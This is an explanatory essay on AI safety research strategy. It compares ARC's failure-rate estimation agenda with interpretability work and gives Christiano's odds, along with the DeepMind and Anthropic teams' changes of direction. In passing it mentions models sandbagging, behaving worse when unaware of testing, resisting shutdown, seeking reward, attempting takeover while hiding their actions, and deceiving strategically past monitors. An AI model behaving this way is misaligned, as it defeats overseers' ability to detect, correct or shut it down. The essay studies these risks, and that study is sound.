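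### When a partial explanation proves nothing

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to a case where earlier researchers had published conflicting explanations. The task is to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects into the single permutation that has the same effect. There are 120 permutations, so a network can receive 14,400 different pairs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and tested explanations of them as follows:

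1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the minimum margin by which the idealised network's score for the correct answer beats the others.
3. Calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The new explanation gave a guarantee in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The idealised network has the same margin on every input, which probably explains why so few guarantees fell in between.

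According to an earlier explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to permutations within certain groups. This explanation is true of all 100 networks, but it gave a guarantee of 0% for each, because it doesn't determine how the neurons work together. As with the five neurons in the AlgZoo network, facts about individual neurons were not enough to calculate how well the whole network performs.

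The failed proofs were also informative. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that many did depart from the new explanation. The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks in which they could identify no departure. The causal experiments used to support the earlier explanation were less informative, because they gave similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

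*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations found by any method. These proofs are better suited to confirming good explanations than to rejecting bad ones. A poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof might have given a looser bound than necessary.

Filling a gap in an explanation can also make a proof much shorter. Earlier accounts of networks that do modular addition (addition on a clock face) treated one layer as a black box or described it by listing its output for every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral by summing many small pieces. This let them compute a bound on the layer's error in time proportional to its size.

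### The price in scale

All these proofs were written by people for one type of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a model with a single set of features. If the features describe one layer with an error of at most ε, and the next layer can magnify differences by at most a factor K, then the error after that layer is at most

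Kε + the new error introduced there.

Repeating this for every layer gives a bound for the whole model, but the bound grows quickly. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, so that each layer could double the error, the error from the first layer alone could grow about a thousandfold. On a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds within a single layer but not for the full model.

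Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 80%, so the proof has to allow for less error from them. It also made the crosscoder's reconstruction about 20% worse, which means the features describe the model less accurately.

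*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates guaranteed upper bounds on the kind of error that ARC did not track in the 432-weight network. It studies sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are similar networks that imitate one of a model's layers. The bounds cover how far the imitation can differ from the real activations when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the bound was fairly small in the first layers but so large in later ones that Ladner and Althoff doubt whether the features there have any useful meaning. They also found actual inputs with large errors, so the large bounds were not just the result of a pessimistic proof.

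Retraining one autoencoder to account for these limits reduced its limit by about 90%. Even so, the method could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive a change of synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the smallest rewordings. Current verification methods can't handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff analysed each layer separately. Their results therefore give no limit on how often the model produces a bad output.

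Compact proofs have one safety advantage over ARC's estimators. A false explanation can only lower the guarantee, because the program checks the explanation against the weights. ARC doesn't require its estimator to check the advice it receives, so false advice could make the estimate too high or too low. ARC argues that the advice will be reliable if it comes from an algorithm that has followed the network's training.

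### A number without a readable explanation

Estimating a failure rate doesn't always require an explanation that people can follow. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on wide random networks, which contain no learned circuits.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes what a similar success with a trained, chess-playing AI would look like. An estimator should be able to predict how often the AI wins from a given position with less compute than playing the games takes. If the AI had decided not to play well in certain situations, the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. The estimator would never indicate that the AI was not trying, and it could not explain the rules of chess to a person.

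Christiano expects the same to hold for takeover attempts. Developers would estimate the probability that investigating some incident would reveal something terrible, and that probability would rise sharply when the model started such an attempt. They could act on that warning without knowing what the model was planning. To find out, they would have to investigate or query the estimator further. The probability might not rise at all if the model could hide its actions from any investigation.

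## How researchers on each side judge the odds

No one can yet use an explanation of a large trained network to work out its failure rate, and researchers can only judge whether this will ever be possible. Paul Christiano has given the most explicit odds. Interpretability researchers have mostly shown their judgement by changing what they work on.

### Ten per cent for full success

Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in summer 2026 and gave his odds in *Returning to ARC*. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. This covers only full success, and only if it comes before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC would have to:

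- find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently
- make this work for models trained on real-world data, by separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes
- use the explanations to make accurate estimates, including of quantities that sampling can't reach

Christiano sees two main bets behind the plan. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, given the record of mathematics and physics. The second, which he gives a chance below 50%, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Training finds behaviours by automatic search, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. If the two chances were, for illustration, 90% and 45%, both bets would succeed about 40% of the time. The deadline and the other requirements would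 then have to account for the drop to 10%.

In late 2022, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan at the time into three steps: define an explanation formally, find explanations for important behaviours, and check whether a particular case of a behaviour happens for the reason explained. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It had no simple argument that finding the explanations was feasible, and called that step the main technical risk. The definition has also been slow to develop and is still incomplete.

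That history is a reason for caution about another of Christiano's forecasts. He writes that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027. The bet is easier to test than it was in 2022. In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano says that explaining purely computational systems is now a clean subproblem. ARC could not blame a failure there on behaviour that depends on brute facts about the world. The AlgZoo networks are systems of this kind, and Christiano admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. But researchers who miss a target can usually think of one more idea to try, and Christiano doesn't say which result would make ARC stop. His closest statement is that ARC is prepared to give up on any individual method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

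He also estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. If the whole 10% chance of success came from this work, and success removed all the risk, the reduction would be 2 percentage points, five times his figure. His figure is lower because he expects success to cut the risk a lot but not eliminate it, and because ARC might have some chance of succeeding later without the present work. The 0.4-point reduction also includes what he calls smaller paths to impact, so he can't be expecting partial success to reduce the risk by much.

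### A backup plan

Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He presents ARC's agenda as the most promising single backup in case that happens.

Christiano argues for a backup because he thinks existing methods would probably fail together. Many of them try to shape training so that models generalise well, and none of these will work if very capable models learn to seek reward however developers train them. Monitoring and control stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. Better detection would still help reveal the problem, but it wouldn't fix it. Christiano counts the less ambitious kinds of interpretability among the methods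 for shaping generalisation and detecting misalignment, so he expects them to have the same limits.

A commenter on the post thought 20–30% was far too low, because none of the alignment techniques that developers use seemed to have any chance of scaling. If the commenter is right, the world needs a backup more than Christiano believes. But Christiano also thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle scale to superhuman AI and that developers will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's, because it would then be better to put more effort into the existing methods.

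Christiano thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed than ambitious interpretability, though he admits he is biased. His best argument is that ARC has a fairly precise standard for what counts as an explanation, so it can tell that it isn't finished. This standard helps ARC measure progress, but it doesn't make explanations easier to find.

### Hilton's smaller goal and Matolcsi's doubts

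Hilton thought that his intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments, would quite likely be useful for something if ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks. He also hoped the research would produce something good along the way, but his argument didn't depend on it. His optimism is compatible with Christiano's 10% because Hilton's goal is easier, "useful for something" is a much lower standard than a large cut in takeover risk, and his "quite likely" assumes that ARC gets the framework to work.

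Matolcsi explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. His objections apply more to the full plan than to using simple estimators in training, so he is most pessimistic about complete success.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommended Matolcsi's posts to its own readers. In ARC's newer account of the agenda, Michael Winer writes that much of what is now central, including the matching sampling principle, came after those posts. Matolcsi's essay is therefore out of date as a description of ARC's plans, but his doubt about feasibility still applies. ARC's present aim is harder than the one he criticised, and its success on random networks doesn't resolve his doubt, since those networks haven't learned anything.

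### Two teams change direction

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that misaligned models are much harder to detect when nobody knows why they do what they do. He set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The goal is demanding, but a method could meet it and still leave much of the network unexplained. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic's own interpretability researchers don't consider their tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

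Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had aimed at a complete reverse-engineering of neural networks and was disappointed with the progress, both its own and other people's. It still considered near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, for reasons that include these:

- Sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors, which show no sign of going away.
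- When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts can compensate, so causal experiments don't give clean answers.
- Models increasingly work as agents, and their behaviour then depends on random sampling, many rounds of interaction and the results of using tools.

The team also blamed how it had measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it couldn't say what a smaller error would make possible. It now judges methods by whether they help with a concrete task that stands in for a future safety problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

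Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers steered the model away from recognizing that it was being tested. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals and got the steering direction from a single pair of prompts. They acknowledge that such steering might itself cause some misbehaviour, but they don't think it did here.

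The team described ambitious work as one bet among several and didn't say it should stop, but argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical problems. The team holds this view partly because it wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives within two to five years.

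Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its focus because a complete account had proved difficult and because demand for more immediately useful work had grown. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also need to find out why models misbehaved in real incidents. The team still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

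### What the change of direction is evidence for

These decisions are good evidence that partial results are useful. Both teams could study leading models from the inside and had spent years on the more ambitious goal, yet they moved to work that relies on incomplete understanding. They would hardly have done this if they thought such understanding was useless until complete. Their judgement doesn't prove that looking inside a model beats black-box methods, which often did just as well in audits. The DeepMind team acknowledges this. When it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt was enough to show that the model was confused about which instruction took priority.

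The two decisions are also evidence against complete understanding in the near future, since a team that expected to finish within two or three years would have had a strong reason to carry on. They are weaker evidence about the longer term. Models had become more capable and were behaving in more worrying ways, which made practical work more valuable, so the change could make sense even if the odds of eventual success had stayed the same. The decisions are also not independent, because DeepMind's main example was Anthropic's work and the DeepMind team thanks Lindsey for his comments.

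The DeepMind team's pragmatic approach assumes that networks contain some legible structure that drives their main behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes came from the legible structure, and it is willing to ignore the messy rules or merely put limits on them. That is sensible for explaining why a model behaves as it usually does, but a failure that happens once in a billion inputs might well come from the messy rules.

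### The remaining case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), arguing that the ambitious programme is far from dead. He points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and that more rigorously match what the network does, including his own group's work on networks with sparse connections. He also argues that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what a model is doing. This answers the charge that the field has stalled, but it doesn't show that such circuits will together explain a whole leading model.

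Other critics objected to judging research by its expected uses. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but replies that researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it. Its members disagree about how much to do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from the same month, takes a position between the two camps, agreeing with the pragmatists that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data but arguing that both camps miss something.

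The most optimistic claim came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he disputes the main reason for building sparse autoencoders, the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He had helped establish that belief through early work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had seemed interpretable. He now reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

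Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the choice of thresholds. His employer also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes some reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

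Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably refer to different things, so both could be roughly right. Cammarata counts a neuron if someone can say what it responds to. Hilton uses ARC's standard, that an explanation should be good enough to predict how well the network performs. ARC can describe several neurons in the 432-weight AlgZoo network, for example, but can't calculate the network's accuracy. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If his results hold up, they would make audits easier and remove one obstacle to a complete account, but they would not show that anyone can work out a failure rate from labelled neurons.

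### A simple comparison of the bets

The expected value of a research programme is roughly

(chance of full success × value of full success) + (chance of partial success × value of partial success).

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works. Full success in either programme has a value of 1.

| | Estimation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 3% × 1 = 0.03 |
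| Partial success | 40% × 0.05 = 0.02 | 70% × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Estimation comes out slightly ahead, by 0.12 to 0.10. Most of its value comes from a 10% chance of full success, while most of the value of interpretability comes from partial success. The two programmes tie if a partial estimator is worth nothing. They also tie if estimation's chance of full success is 8% instead of 10%, and nobody can judge such chances to within two percentage points. If partial interpretability is worth 0.15 instead of 0.1, interpretability leads by 0.135 to 0.12. People who agree on nearly all the facts can therefore reasonably disagree about the ranking.

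The value of full success is uncertain too. Christiano is convinced that full success would transform alignment, but says this shouldn't be obvious to others. One commenter on his post argued that people can't tell from any explanation of a model's computation which differences in its behaviour matter to them, since that depends on what they want and on the situation.

### What the sum leaves out

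The totals are for whole programmes, but a funder or a new researcher has to decide where one more person would help most. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on pragmatic interpretability, and 1 to 10 on *Heuristic explanations*, its entry for ARC's kind of work. Dividing the invented totals by 45 people for interpretability and 5 for estimation gives about 0.002 and 0.024 per person. These are averages, though, and the sixth person on a hard theoretical problem may add much less than the first five did. ARC also expected to grow rapidly in late 2026, so the gap may already be smaller.

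Work that has uses now is easier to fund. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An estimator that works only on random networks has no obvious customers. A donor who wants to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen therefore has some reason to prefer estimation, even if the two programmes are equally valuable.

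The calculation also values each programme in isolation. Suppose that existing methods, including partial interpretability, break down in 25% of cases, and that partial interpretability is worth nothing in those cases. To be worth 0.1 on average, it must be worth 0.133 in the rest. If nothing else changes, the programmes are almost level when existing methods hold up, at 0.123 for interpretability and 0.12 for estimation. When existing methods break down, estimation is still worth 0.12, but interpretability is worth only 0.03. This puts numbers on Christiano's case for a backup, and it depends on his assumption that existing methods fail together.

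Full success in one programme is probably also correlated with full success in the other, since both need trained networks to have explanations that somebody can find. If the two outcomes were independent, with chances of 10% and 3%, the chance that at least one programme fully succeeds would be 12.7%. If interpretability could succeed only where estimation also did, that chance would be 10%, and ambitious interpretability would add nothing to the chance of a complete solution.

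Quick feedback reduces the expected effort spent on a project that will probably fail. If ten people plan to spend five years on a project with a 90% chance of failure, they will use 50 person-years. If half of the failures become obvious after one year and the team then stops, the expected effort falls to 32 person-years and the chance of success stays the same. Christiano's forecast of 6 to 12 months is therefore part of the argument for trying, and the argument is weaker if ARC continues regardless after that time.

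Pragmatic interpretability gets feedback much faster. The DeepMind team tries to learn within two weeks whether an exploratory project is working. But relying on fast feedback favours problems where researchers can already measure success, and a good score may not carry over to the models they worry about. The team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically.
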